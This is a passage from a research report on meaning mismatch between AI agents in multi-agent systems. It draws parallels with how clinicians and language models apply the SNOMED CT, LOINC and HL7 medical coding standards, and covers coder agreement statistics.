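Suppose each handoff between agents has a probability q of a mismatch, independent of the other handoffs. The probability that n handoffs all avoid a mismatch is (1 − q)^n, so the probability of at least one mismatch is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 5%, the probability of at least one mismatch is about 23% over five handoffs, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty.

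However, handoffs rarely fail independently. Two agents that understand "stable" differently will disagree whenever the same kind of case comes up, and an agent that lacks a definition may make the same error on every run. If handoffs fail 5% of the time on average, the probability that at least one of five fails could be anywhere from 5%, if all five always fail together, to 25%, if no two ever fail in the same run.

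Averages can also hide a bad pair of agents. Suppose one pair in ten misunderstands half of its messages and the other nine pairs misunderstand none. The average rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one mismatch in five handoffs is 97% for the bad pair and zero for the rest. The average chance across all ten pairs is about 10%, less than half of what the formula predicts.

The formula counts mismatches, which do not always lead to a wrong outcome. A later agent may catch the error, or a second misreading may happen to undo the first. But an early misreading can make later ones more likely, because every later agent works from a text that already differs from the source.

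Researchers use the term "semantic drift" for a change in what a label conveys along such a chain. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, contrast it with errors in older distributed software, where a program sends either the right message or the wrong one. They argue that messages between language models can shift in meaning over several rounds without an obvious error at any step. Their experiment measured forecast accuracy, not drift.

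Huang and colleagues tried to measure drift across a chain of three agents. An "engineer" read a technical report on a product and wrote an interpretation. An "advertising designer" saw only the interpretation and drafted an advertisement, and a "product manager" saw only the draft and polished it. GPT-5 then compared the final advertisement with the report and scored it from 1 to 10.

| Score | What it stands for |
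|---|---|
| 1 | Facts fully match the report |
| 2–3 | Mild exaggeration, such as "extremely fast" for "fast" |
| 4–6 | Important limits left out |
| 7–8 | Severe inaccuracy, such as a battery life that held only in the laboratory |
| 9–10 | Claims with no source in the report |

The researchers ran the chain three times for each of five products. The average score was 6.33 for three of the products, and 5.67 and 7.33 for the other two. They also sorted 61 deviations by type and counted 32 omissions, 24 exaggerations, 3 misrepresentations and 2 fabrications.

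A single score of this kind cannot distinguish changed meaning from lost detail. The scale ranks types of error but does not count errors, so an advertisement that leaves out one limit can score the same as one that leaves out several. Averaging makes this worse because a mean of 6.33 could come from scores of 6, 6 and 7 or from 5, 5 and 9, and only the second set would include a fabrication.

The types also overlap. In one example from the scoring guide, an advertisement calls a product "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in pools. The guide treats this as a missing limit, but "waterproof" has also come to cover the sea. One could tell the two apart by checking the same case, such as use in seawater, against both texts. If the report rules it out, the chain has lost a detail when the advertisement leaves the question open, and has changed the meaning when the advertisement allows it.

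The study also does not show how much of the drift the handoffs caused. Huang and colleagues did not have a single agent write an advertisement directly from the report for comparison, and advertisements tend to exaggerate and omit limits even when they have one author. The judge saw only the first and last texts, so its scores do not show which agent introduced an error. The researchers suspect that drift arises because later agents cannot check the source. They suggest that giving every agent all the earlier documents could reduce drift, though this would take more computing.

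### Change over time

Agents that agree on what a term means can stop agreeing when their developer updates one of them, even though their messages look the same as before.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples from a particular job, can have the same effect. One agent might learn "high-risk" from a fraud team's records and another from a complaints team's. An update can even cause an agent to misread its own notes, if the old version saved a list of "high-risk" customers and the new version uses a different concept of the term. Tool parameters and schema versions can become mismatched in a similar way.

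Word use may also shift while the models stay fixed. In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook, a discussion site with more than 170,000 registered AI agents. They compared its first eight weeks with eight weeks of Reddit and 19 years of PTT, a Taiwanese forum. For each week on MoltBook and Reddit, and each month on PTT, they gave every word a vector based on the words that appeared near it, then measured how far the vector moved by the next week or month.

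| | MoltBook | Reddit | PTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drift per period | 0.226 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| Overlap in a word's nearest neighbours | 0.268 | 0.384 | 0.332 |
| Correlation between successive drifts | 0.167 | 0.313 | 0.622 |

Words on MoltBook drifted about twice as far in meaning as words on the human forums. One was "crustafarian", a name for followers of a religious movement that agents on the site had founded. More than 500 agents adopted it. In the early weeks it appeared near words such as "tenets", and later near "scripture" and "taoism".

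On the human forums, how much a word drifted in one period helped predict how much it drifted in the next. Lin and colleagues found no significant dependence over time on MoltBook, where the correlations were similar after the weeks were shuffled. They suggest that human users build on a community's past use of a word, while conversations on MoltBook don't change the models' weights.

A comparison with a new human forum makes this explanation less certain. In the first eight weeks of a Reddit forum about AI-assisted programming, the correlation was statistically significant but half of MoltBook's, at 0.082. Average drift was 0.461, twice MoltBook's. Lin and colleagues attribute the high drift to the forum's rapid growth and do not treat the figure as comparable. But MoltBook was also in its first eight weeks, so growth may explain some of its drift too.

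A change in a word's vector also does not show that any agent changed its concept. The vector for "moltspay" moved from near payment tools to near command-line tools, but agents may have meant the same product throughout and discussed it in new contexts. The study did not test whether two agents understood a word differently, or cover model updates or fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier research on MoltBook in which agents almost never repaired a conversation after a challenge. That is worrying because a challenge is one of the few chances agents have to discover that they mean different things.

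### How many failures concern meaning

Many later papers take their failure figures from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Its taxonomy, MAST, sorts failures in seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 modes. The paper's most recent version draws on 1,642 records of agents at work and puts about 32% of failures under "inter-agent misalignment". An earlier version put the share at 37%, which *Beyond the Leaderboard* also reports. That 37% plus the 42% for specification problems gives the 79% that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov quote.

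*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses MAST to classify the failures of investigating agents, lists the six modes within inter-agent misalignment.

| Mode | Share of all failures | Relation to concept mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning does not match action | 13.2% | A fault within one agent |
| Agent strays from the task | 7.4% | Possible cause, among many |
| Agent fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Closest match |
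| Conversation restarts | 2.2% | Unlikely |
| Agent ignores another's input | 1.9% | Unlikely |
| Agent withholds information | 0.8% | Missing fact, not meaning |

Only the failure to ask for clarification comes close to concept mismatch, and it makes up about a fifth of the category. This 6.8% is not an estimate of how common concept mismatch is, because some of the agents that failed to ask understood the words but lacked a fact. The count may also miss some mismatches. If two agents both write "high-risk" but mean different things by it, someone reading the log sees no ambiguity. The resulting failure could be recorded as straying from the task or faulty checking, or not recorded at all.

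More recent work suggests that agents can often correct a difference in interpretation once it becomes visible. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed debates, mostly between open models. In a typical debate, agents answered separately, read one another's answers and explanations, and revised their own over up to five rounds. Nearly 95% of the failed debates included a failure to recover from an earlier mistake, and 83% included a problem with how the group reached agreement, with some debates counted under several headings. Interpretation mismatches were among the easier errors for the agents to correct.

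Differences in meaning are easier to notice in a debate. All the agents answer the same question, so a difference in how they read it tends to show up in their answers. In a pipeline such as the power grid's, each agent does a different job, so their outputs can't be compared in this way.

A misreading shared by the whole group was much harder to remove. Pitre and colleagues found that a wrong framing persisted after correction in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of successful ones. Missing facts also mattered. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-step questions. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

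### When shared word meanings help

Agents that have never worked together can also coordinate by using the meanings of ordinary words. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using games in which independently developed agents had to cooperate without agreeing on anything beforehand.

In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. She can signal to him with a light, which uses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that he can see the animal. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he is wrong. Removing the wall therefore guarantees 5 points, and signalling does better on average only if there is a more than 75% chance that both players read the light the same way.

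The light has no ordinary meaning in this game, and the agents coordinated poorly. In one round, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Before choosing, Gemini had noted that neither option was better. Some models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, which left Bob with an even chance of being right. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time at first, but only about 5% after the researchers told it that its partner was a copy of itself.

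Agents did much better when names or features suggested an answer. In a game called Tiny Hanabi Fixed, they wrote programs to play for them and scored nearly perfectly with unfamiliar partners. They independently matched A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical and numerical order. Older learning algorithms, which cannot use such associations, choose a safe option with a lower reward. In Hint-Guess, where one player uses a card to hint at the card the other should choose, agents that chose each move themselves scored as well as human players and used the same strategies. Agents that wrote programs did poorly because they relied on arbitrary rules such as sorting the cards.

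These results help explain why concept mismatch can be easy to overlook. In the payments example, the ordinary meaning of "high-risk" was enough for the agents to agree on the stolen card and the supermarket purchase without first agreeing on a definition, but it does not settle whether three times the customer's usual amount is enough to make a payment high-risk.

Shared associations can also compete with a better strategy. In the original Tiny Hanabi, the best plan matches A with 2 and C with 1. Some agents found this plan and others followed alphabetical order, so they scored lower when paired together. In another game, players had to choose the same lever. One lever was worth slightly more, and another had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, whereas Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever worth more. Alphabetical order can also fail to coordinate agents that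 use different languages, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents a short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. When agents chose their moves directly, the instruction reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. In the cat-and-dog game, agents consistently removed the wall after receiving it. But the instruction made agents too cautious in games where they could have established a convention as they played.

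Newer models did not reliably coordinate better. In the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, so a developer who upgraded one player could make the pair worse at a game it had previously played safely.

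## SNOMED: building a clinical vocabulary and getting people to apply it alike

The agents in these games could rely only on the ordinary meanings of words. A controlled vocabulary fixes the meanings in advance. SNOMED CT is the one medicine uses to record diseases, findings, procedures, body parts, organisms and much else, and it has 368,285 active concepts, according to *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* (2026). Building such a vocabulary does not ensure that people will choose the same code for the same patient.

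### From pathology codes to SNOMED CT

The College of American Pathologists published the Systematized Nomenclature of Pathology in 1965. It let pathologists describe a specimen by combining codes for the part of the body, the change in the tissue, its cause and its effects. In the 1970s the College extended the scheme to the rest of medicine and renamed it the Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine, or SNOMED. Larger editions followed in 1979 and 1993, and an edition in 2000 added definitions that a computer could reason with.

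Britain had a separate system. In the early 1980s James Read, a family doctor, devised short codes for keeping patient records on a computer. The National Health Service later expanded these Read codes into a vocabulary called Clinical Terms. The College and the Health Service merged the two vocabularies into SNOMED CT, which first appeared in 2002. An international body of member countries, now called SNOMED International, has owned and maintained it since 2007.

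### One disorder in SNOMED CT

Pneumococcal pneumonia, a lung infection with the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, has the identifier 233607000. The number carries no information about lungs or bacteria. Its last digit is a check digit, calculated from the others to catch typing errors. The concept also has a full name, "Pneumococcal pneumonia (disorder)", and can have any number of synonyms, which let doctors search in their own words. For example, someone who types "blackout" will find "Syncope (disorder)".

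Each concept belongs to a hierarchy of "is a" links and can have several parents. Pneumococcal pneumonia is a bacterial pneumonia, which is both a pneumonia and a bacterial infection. A search for any of these broader concepts will also find patients coded with pneumococcal pneumonia.

SNOMED CT also defines concepts by their relations to one another, in a family of formal languages called description logic. A simplified version for this disorder needs three statements:

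- Pneumococcal pneumonia ≡ Pneumonia ⊓ ∃ causative agent. *Streptococcus pneumoniae*
- Bacterial pneumonia ≡ Pneumonia ⊓ ∃ causative agent. Bacterium
- *Streptococcus pneumoniae* ⊑ Bacterium

≡ means "is exactly", ⊓ means "and", ∃ means "has some" and ⊑ means "is a kind of". A program can work out from these statements that pneumococcal pneumonia is a bacterial pneumonia, so the maintainers don't have to enter that link by hand. Every case of pneumococcal pneumonia is a pneumonia caused by the bacterium *S. pneumoniae*, so it meets the definition of bacterial pneumonia.

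No vocabulary can hold a code for every combination of disease, cause, place and severity. Users can therefore combine codes into an expression, a practice known as postcoordination. SNOMED International gives the example of taking bacterial pneumonia and narrowing its cause:

bacterial pneumonia : causative agent = *Streptococcus pneumoniae*

By the definitions above, this expression means the same as 233607000, and a program can prove it. Such a proof requires complete definitions, which many concepts lack. *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* (Vikström, Skånér et al., 2007) reported that 85% of active concepts were "primitive" in 2006, which means that their recorded relations did not fully express their meaning. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa et al., 2018) still described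 incomplete definitions as pervasive.

Even a complete definition relates a concept to other concepts but doesn't specify which cases the concept covers. *On the Annotation of Health Care Pathways* points out that SNOMED CT's terms come without explicit diagnostic criteria. A definition can link "severe asthma" to "asthma" and "severe", but two doctors may still differ over which patients have it, just as the two payment agents differ over "high-risk".

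### Rules for keeping meanings fixed

Much of this design follows twelve requirements that Cimino set out in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998), drawing on about a decade of research into why earlier vocabularies had disappointed their users. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (2026) calls these requirements foundational for clinical terminologies, and *Medical Vocabularies*, SNOMED International's training page for its authors, goes through them one by one.

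| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| A code has exactly one meaning | "MI" could be myocardial infarction, mitral insufficiency or medical informatics |
| A meaning has only one code | A search for one code misses patients who have the other |
| A code keeps its meaning for good, and nobody reuses it | Renaming "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C" gives patients from 1980 a diagnosis that no doctor made |
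| The identifier carries no information | If 1280 must sit under 1200, maintainers run out of numbers and cannot move a concept without changing its code |
| A concept can have several parents | Hepatorenal syndrome appears under liver disease but not under kidney disease, or the reverse |
| The vocabulary offers several levels of detail | A family doctor has to specify a type of diabetes, or a specialist cannot |
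| No code means "not elsewhere classified" | The code's meaning shifts whenever the vocabulary gains a new code |

The last rule concerns a form of semantic drift, which is also Cimino's term for it. A vocabulary might have codes for hepatitis A, hepatitis B and "hepatitis, not elsewhere classified". The third code covers hepatitis C until the maintainers add a separate code for it. If 40 of the 100 patients given the catch-all code each year had hepatitis C, the yearly count would then fall to 60, although neither the disease nor the code's name had changed. The payment agents would have the same problem with a label such as "other risk".

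Renaming a code is harmless if its meaning stays the same. In Cimino's example, maintainers can rename "pacemaker" to "implantable pacemaker" when they add a code for a different kind, provided the old code always meant the implantable kind.

Cimino also wants definitions kept apart from other medical knowledge. The definition of pneumococcal pneumonia should include the bacterium that causes it, but not treatment with penicillin. Message standards such as HL7's, rather than the vocabulary, govern where a code appears in a record.

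Cimino accepts that the rule of one code per meaning will sometimes fail. A doctor may record pneumonia in the left lower lobe by adding a location to the code for pneumonia. If the vocabulary later gains a single code for "left lower lobe pneumonia", earlier and later records will code the same condition differently. Cimino proposes using a program to detect from the definitions that the two are equivalent.

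### Errors and corrections

The vocabulary has not always met these standards. Vikström and colleagues found separate concepts for a congenital anomaly of the digestive "system", "tract" and "organ", and no clear rules for choosing between "abnormality", "anomaly", "deformity" and "malformation". Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues found that "Diabetic monitoring" had no link to diabetes, so a program that followed the links from diabetes would miss it. SNOMED CT also had no code for classic Hodgkin lymphoma at the time, so coders given that diagnosis had to choose the broader parent concept or guess at one of its children.

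SNOMED International corrects such errors in regular releases, adding missing concepts and rewriting definitions. If a code is ambiguous or a duplicate, the maintainers mark it inactive, record the reason and usually point to a replacement. They don't delete it, because old patient records still contain it. *SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026), which describes a system for coding hospital notes, reports that 100 of the concepts in an annotated collection were inactive in the August 2025 Australian edition. Hospitals that install releases at different times can therefore have different codes for the same condition for a while.

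Software can also prevent some errors when staff add concepts that the vocabulary lacks. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* (2026) tested a tool that uses a language model for this work in several Korean hospital networks. With the tool, the rate of duplicates fell by 83% and violations of SNOMED CT's modelling rules fell by 72%.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

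A vocabulary could follow all of Cimino's rules and still fail if people apply its codes differently. Researchers test this by giving the same material to several coders who work independently. The simplest result is the share of cases in which they choose the same code. But coders who choose at random will sometimes match, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned codes at random but used each code as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

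The policy agent and the execution agent agree on six of the ten payments, so p_o is 0.6. The policy agent labels 70% of the payments "high-risk" and the execution agent labels 30%. If they assigned labels independently at random at these rates, both would label a payment "high-risk" 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3) and "not high-risk" another 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7), so p_e is 0.42. Kappa is therefore (0.6 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or 0.31. On a widely used scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair", values from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and values above 0.80 as "almost perfect".

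Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. In the study by Vikström and colleagues, the two coders matched disease categories to SNOMED CT concepts and judged whether each match was complete or partial. They gave the same judgement 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.49. Both had answered "complete" for almost nine matches in ten, and random answers at those rates would have agreed about 78% of the time.

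Like the contradiction rate, kappa depends on the choice of cases. Adding the twenty extra supermarket purchases would raise it from 0.31 to 0.53.

Coders choosing among hundreds of thousands of codes seldom agree by chance, so kappa is close to raw agreement. Some studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement but can handle more than two coders and partial matches. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8 before they call the consensus good.

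### How often coders agree

*Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts* (Andrews, Richesson and Krischer, 2007) is one of the best-known tests of coding agreement. Three companies that sell coding services each coded 319 questions and answers from the forms of 15 rare-disease studies. They had to capture the core concept of every question and could combine codes. There was little agreement among the companies, even by a very liberal definition.

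Some of the disagreement might have come from different expressions with the same logical meaning. *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding* (Andrews, Patrick and colleagues, 2008) checked this by using a program to rewrite every coding in a standard form. Even then, the two companies that agreed most had equivalent codings for only 33% of the items. (Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues give 33% as the agreement among all three companies in the first study, but by the second study's measure, all three can have agreed on at most 33% of the items.) The program could relate the two codings in about half of the comparisons, mostly because one was broader than the other.

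The software used to search the vocabulary also affects how often people choose the same code. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues describe an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which three physicians all chose the same code in 44% of cases with one browser and 53% with another.

The European Union paid for a larger test, ASSESS CT, to help decide whether its members should adopt SNOMED CT. Miñarro-Giménez, Cornet and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative analysis of manual annotation of clinical text samples*, collected 60 short extracts from medical documents, ten in each of six languages, and had each one translated into the other five. Two annotators per language (three for French) coded the same 20 extracts. Some tests used SNOMED CT and others used a mixture of other vocabularies.

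| | SNOMED CT | Other vocabularies |
|---|---|---|
| English: share of content covered | 86% | 88% |
| English: alpha, codes only | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Swedish: share of content covered | 87% | 59% |
| Swedish: alpha, codes only | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The English annotators could find codes for most of the content, but they often chose different ones. When the researchers also required agreement on how well a code fitted, alpha for SNOMED CT fell to 0.37. The other English vocabularies had seven times as many concepts and gave almost the same results, so the problem was not specific to SNOMED CT. The Swedish annotators agreed more when they had fewer concepts to choose from, but much of the text was then left without a code. Across all the languages, though, the researchers found no reliable link between coverage and agreement.

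A closer look at the English results gives a lower figure. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues divided the 20 extracts into 231 phrases and had two experts write a reference coding. Both annotators matched the reference exactly on 50 phrases, or 21.6%. They agreed with each other but not with the reference on another 17, so they agreed on 67 phrases in total, or 29%.

Two rheumatologists agreed much more often in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025). They coded the same 291 lines from the diagnosis lists in hospital letters and chose exactly the same codes for 73% of the lines that could be compared. Agreement was 82% on lines with one diagnosis but only 8% on lines with several. The task was much narrower than in ASSESS CT. Both doctors worked in the specialty the letters came from, the lines were short,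 and the researchers compared only the codes for diagnoses and other clinical findings.

Written rules can also help. In the study by Vikström and colleagues, two coders worked through 972 disease categories in three batches and agreed on new rules after each of the first two. One rule told them to avoid a group of poorly defined SNOMED CT concepts whose names matched the disease categories word for word. Their agreement on the SNOMED CT concept rose from 69% in the first batch to 83% in the last. Only about one point of that rise would be due to the last batch having fewer categories that combine several diseases, on which the coders agreed less often. Both coders were experienced and wrote the rules themselves, so other people might gain less from them.

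### Why coders choose different codes

Coders may disagree about the patient, about what a code means, or about which of several suitable codes to use, so low agreement on codes does not by itself show concept mismatch.

| Disagreement about | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | "MVT qd" means three cancer drugs daily to one reader and a daily multivitamin to another | Settle the facts and ask for the code again |
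| The code's meaning | One coder takes "slight" to describe an amount of bleeding, the other its severity | Have both code invented cases with every fact stated |
| Near-equivalent codes | One coder writes "Ex-smoker", the other "Smoker" with "In the past" | Ask each whether the other's code would also be right |

Intensive care patients often have several failing organs at once, which leads to many coding disagreements. Misset, Nakache and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, took 100 records from French units and had two outside physicians code each one again. The physicians used ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, which has far fewer codes than SNOMED CT. All three physicians agreed on only 18% of the codes used, and kappa was 0.26. At least one of them coded shock in 31 patients, but all three did so in only nine.

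The treating physician had seen the patient, while the other two physicians had only the written record. If that difference explained the disagreement, the other two should have agreed more with each other than with the treating physician. This was true for acute respiratory failure, where their kappa was 0.42 with each other and about 0.25 with the treating physician. For shock, their kappa with each other was 0.55, which fell between their values of 0.60 and 0.51 with the treating physician. Differences in information therefore seem to explain only part of the disagreement, although the number of patients is small.

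Coders who never meet the patient often have to work from incomplete records. Lucyk, Tang and Quan interviewed 28 professional coders in Alberta for *Barriers to data quality resulting from the process of coding health information* (2017). One estimated that up to 80% of charts arrived without the physician's discharge summary, and coders with quotas of up to 30 inpatient charts a day had little time to return to a chart later. Rules can also prevent coders from recording something they know. For example, a physician may note a test result that shows how advanced a patient's kidney disease is, but the coder is not allowed to interpret it and has to choose "chronic kidney disease, unspecified".

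The Alberta interviews include a clear example of concept mismatch. The coding software assigned the same code to "urosepsis" and "urinary tract infection", but a coordinator later learned from physicians that they did not regard the two as the same condition. A researcher who counted patients by that code would have mixed two groups.

In ASSESS CT, annotators also had trouble distinguishing concepts that differ mainly in their place in the hierarchy. For example, "malignant lymphoma" exists as both a disorder and a change in tissue, and "blood pressure" can refer to a finding or to the quantity being measured. The researchers suggest that written definitions might reduce such disagreements, but did not test this.

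They counted the causes of disagreement, and a phrase could have more than one. "Human issues", including typing errors, unfamiliar abbreviations and failed searches, accounted for 156 of the 247 causes. Gaps in the guidelines accounted for 38, the structure of SNOMED CT for 22, confusingly similar names for another 22, and features of language such as omitted words for nine. By this count, most of the causes lay with the annotators rather than the vocabulary. However, the researchers did not ask the annotators why they had chosen a code, so some misunderstandings of a concept may have been counted as carelessness.

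**Near-equivalent codes.** In ASSESS CT, logical reasoning could not resolve any of the disagreements, even though formal definitions should help most with near-equivalent codes. A program can use such definitions to recognise two expressions as equivalent, but "Ex-smoker", for instance, had no definition linking it to "Smoker" and "In the past", so a program could not recognise that the two codings meant much the same.

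How much such differences matter depends on who or what reads the code. A panel of clinicians rated 98% of the rheumatologists' codings as good or acceptable, although the two rheumatologists had matched exactly on only 73%. The panel included both of them, which may have made it more lenient. A clinician can see that "Ex-smoker" and "Smoker, in the past" describe the same person, but a program that counts only the code for "Ex-smoker" will miss the second. AI agents can read the names, but they often pass codes on to ordinary software.

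A concept can be close to the right one in the hierarchy and still be an unacceptable substitute. Del-Pinto and colleagues found that 60% of the codings the panel rejected were within three steps of the right one. One coder recorded "mild colitis" as "Disorder of colon", one step away, and the panel judged it too broad.

### Laboratory codes

Laboratory tests have their own vocabulary, LOINC, in which near-equivalent codes are common. A LOINC code specifies the substance, the kind of quantity, the specimen and sometimes the method. Glucose in serum or plasma has the code 2345-7 when the laboratory reports it as mass per volume and 14749-6 when it reports moles per volume. The same healthy result is about 99 milligrams per decilitre or 5.5 millimoles per litre, so a program that relied on the wrong code and ignored the units would be wrong by a factor of 18.

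In *Representation of ophthalmology concepts by electronic systems* (2006), three physicians used five vocabularies, including LOINC, to code the same five eye cases. Eye cases contain few laboratory tests, so the study is weak evidence about how laboratories choose codes. In SNOMED CT, the ASSESS CT annotators could code "C-reactive protein" as a substance or as the procedure for measuring it, and their guidelines gave no preference. The collection of hospital notes that Songsiritat used avoids this problem with the convention that the abbreviation for a laboratory test always stands for the measurement.

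### Language models as clinical coders

A language model that assigns SNOMED CT codes writes each identifier digit by digit, so it can produce one that does not exist, an error that people who pick codes from a list cannot make. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on hospital discharge summaries. When the models worked from memory, between 11% and 19% of the codes they wrote were missing from the current US edition. Some of these codes were invented, and others were retired or came from another country's edition. Telling the models exactly which phrases to code did not solve the problem. Newer models may invent fewer codes.

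Invented codes are fairly easy to catch, since a program can look up each one in the official list, but a real code for the wrong concept passes that check. When Born and colleagues marked the phrases for the models, the models chose the reference code only 30% to 45% of the time. That figure probably understates how well the models did, because the reference codes are biased toward one product's way of coding. The researchers work for a company that sells coding software, and they used its product to add annotations to the test set. The count of non-existent codes does not depend on those annotations.

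In another version of the test, a search program found five candidate concepts for each phrase and the model picked one. This almost eliminated non-existent codes, but the models found only 23% to 25% of the reference annotations, compared with 32% to 55% when they worked from memory. A score that gives every concept equal weight improved, probably because non-existent codes no longer lowered it. The researchers made little attempt to tune the search, and a model could not choose the right concept if the search left it out of the five.

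Models can also choose a valid code that the recipient does not expect. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared codes from several models with those that experts had chosen for studies of medicines. Of 364 errors, 268 were omissions, 62 were codes from a different coding system than the experts had used, and only five were malformed or non-existent codes. In the 62 cases, the models typically used SNOMED CT or the drug vocabulary RxNorm where the experts had used a third system. These mismatches resemble correspondence in Shaw and Gaines's sense, and translating between the systems could fix many of them.

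Specialised systems do better than general models but remain well short of human agreement. Songsiritat led SNOMED International's public benchmark in October 2026 with a score of 0.54. The score is the overlap between the text a system marks for each concept and the text human annotators marked for it, averaged over concepts. Pairs of annotators averaged 0.85 on a similar measure, which the organisers treat as the highest score a system could expect. Rare concepts are the main difficulty. The 272 annotated training notes contain only about 3% of the 219,000 concepts a system may need.

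The scoring also penalises some answers that a clinician might accept. A system gets no credit for "kidney stone" if the annotator chose "staghorn calculus", a kind of kidney stone. *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents using systematized nomenclature of medicine* (2026) reports a similar problem with a stroke scale. SNOMED CT includes the scale both as an assessment scale and as something to observe, but the evaluation accepted only one of the two concepts.

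Annotators' habits also affect the score. Six clinicians annotated the benchmark's notes, usually one per note, and each tended to be consistent within a note. Annotators coded every occurrence of the abbreviation "pcp" in 32 notes and none in 38 others. An annotator's treatment of a phrase elsewhere in the same note correctly predicted the next decision about it 83.5% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the phrase alone. A system trained on these notes therefore learns some of the annotators' habits along with SNOMED CT, and those habits may not hold in another hospital.

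Language models already look useful as assistants. The tool that reduced duplicate concepts in Korean hospitals placed the right concept among its first five suggestions for about 93% of diagnoses and surgical procedures, and it cut the time for mapping and writing concepts by about 75%. Some hospitals did especially well, probably because they shared a record system and could reuse codes others had already chosen. *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* (Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas, 2018) found that six medical experts agreed more often when a website suggested codes to them. But coders who follow the same suggestion will agree even when it is wrong, so someone must check separately whether the codes are correct.

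## HL7: message standards and what they leave open

Even if coders always chose the same code, a receiving system could still misread it, because a code's meaning also depends on the field that holds it. The LOINC glucose code 2345-7 identifies what a laboratory should measure when it appears in an order, and what the laboratory has measured when it appears in a result. A program that mistook an order for a result would record that a test had been done when it had not.

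Health Level Seven (HL7), an organisation founded in 1987, publishes the leading standards for the structure of medical messages. Its three generations of standards differ in how much they leave each hospital to decide.

### One glucose result in two formats

HL7's version 2 sends a result as lines of text called segments, with vertical bars between the fields. The main line of a glucose result might read:

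`OBX|1|NM|2345-7^Glucose^LN||182|mg/dL|70-99|H|||F|||202603040815`

A program finds each field by counting the bars. In FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the newest generation, the same result is a small document with a name for every field.

| Information | Version 2 field | FHIR field | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | PID-3, in another segment | subject | The patient's number |
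| Test | OBX-3 | code | 2345-7, from LOINC |
| Kind of value | OBX-2 | valueQuantity | A number |
| Result | OBX-5 | valueQuantity: value | 182 |
| Units | OBX-6 | valueQuantity: unit | mg/dL |
| Normal range | OBX-7 | referenceRange | 70 to 99 |
| Flag | OBX-8 | interpretation | H, for "high" |
| Status | OBX-11 | status | Final |
| Time | OBX-14 | effectiveDateTime | 4 March 2026, 8:15 |

Both formats can carry all these facts, but the code 2345-7 does not specify whether the patient had fasted, and 70 to 99 is a normal range for people who have fasted. "H" means only that the number was above this laboratory's range. If a system passes on the flag without the number and the range, "H" becomes a label like "high-risk", with a cutoff the receiver cannot see.

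### Version 2 and its local agreements

Version 2 dates from the late 1980s, and hospitals adopted it widely. *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack* (Tiwari, Jha and colleagues, 2026) links its success to flexible rules, optional segments and extensive local customisation. A laboratory has to identify the test in OBX-3, but it may use its own code, such as "GLU", instead of the LOINC code. Hospitals can also add their own segments. This flexibility let hospitals connect systems they already owned without rebuilding them.

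The drawback was that the two sides of each connection had to agree on what the fields would hold. If every pair of n systems needs its own agreement, there are n(n − 1)/2 agreements, or 10 for five systems and 190 for twenty. Hospitals can reduce this number by routing messages through a central program that translates between systems, but somebody still has to write and maintain a translation for each system.

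Grahame Grieve, an Australian developer who later proposed FHIR, wrote that version 2 did well because it gave people "loose semantics", and that it does not scale for the same reason (comment on the critical blog HL7 Watch, 2011).

### Version 3 and the dispute over its model

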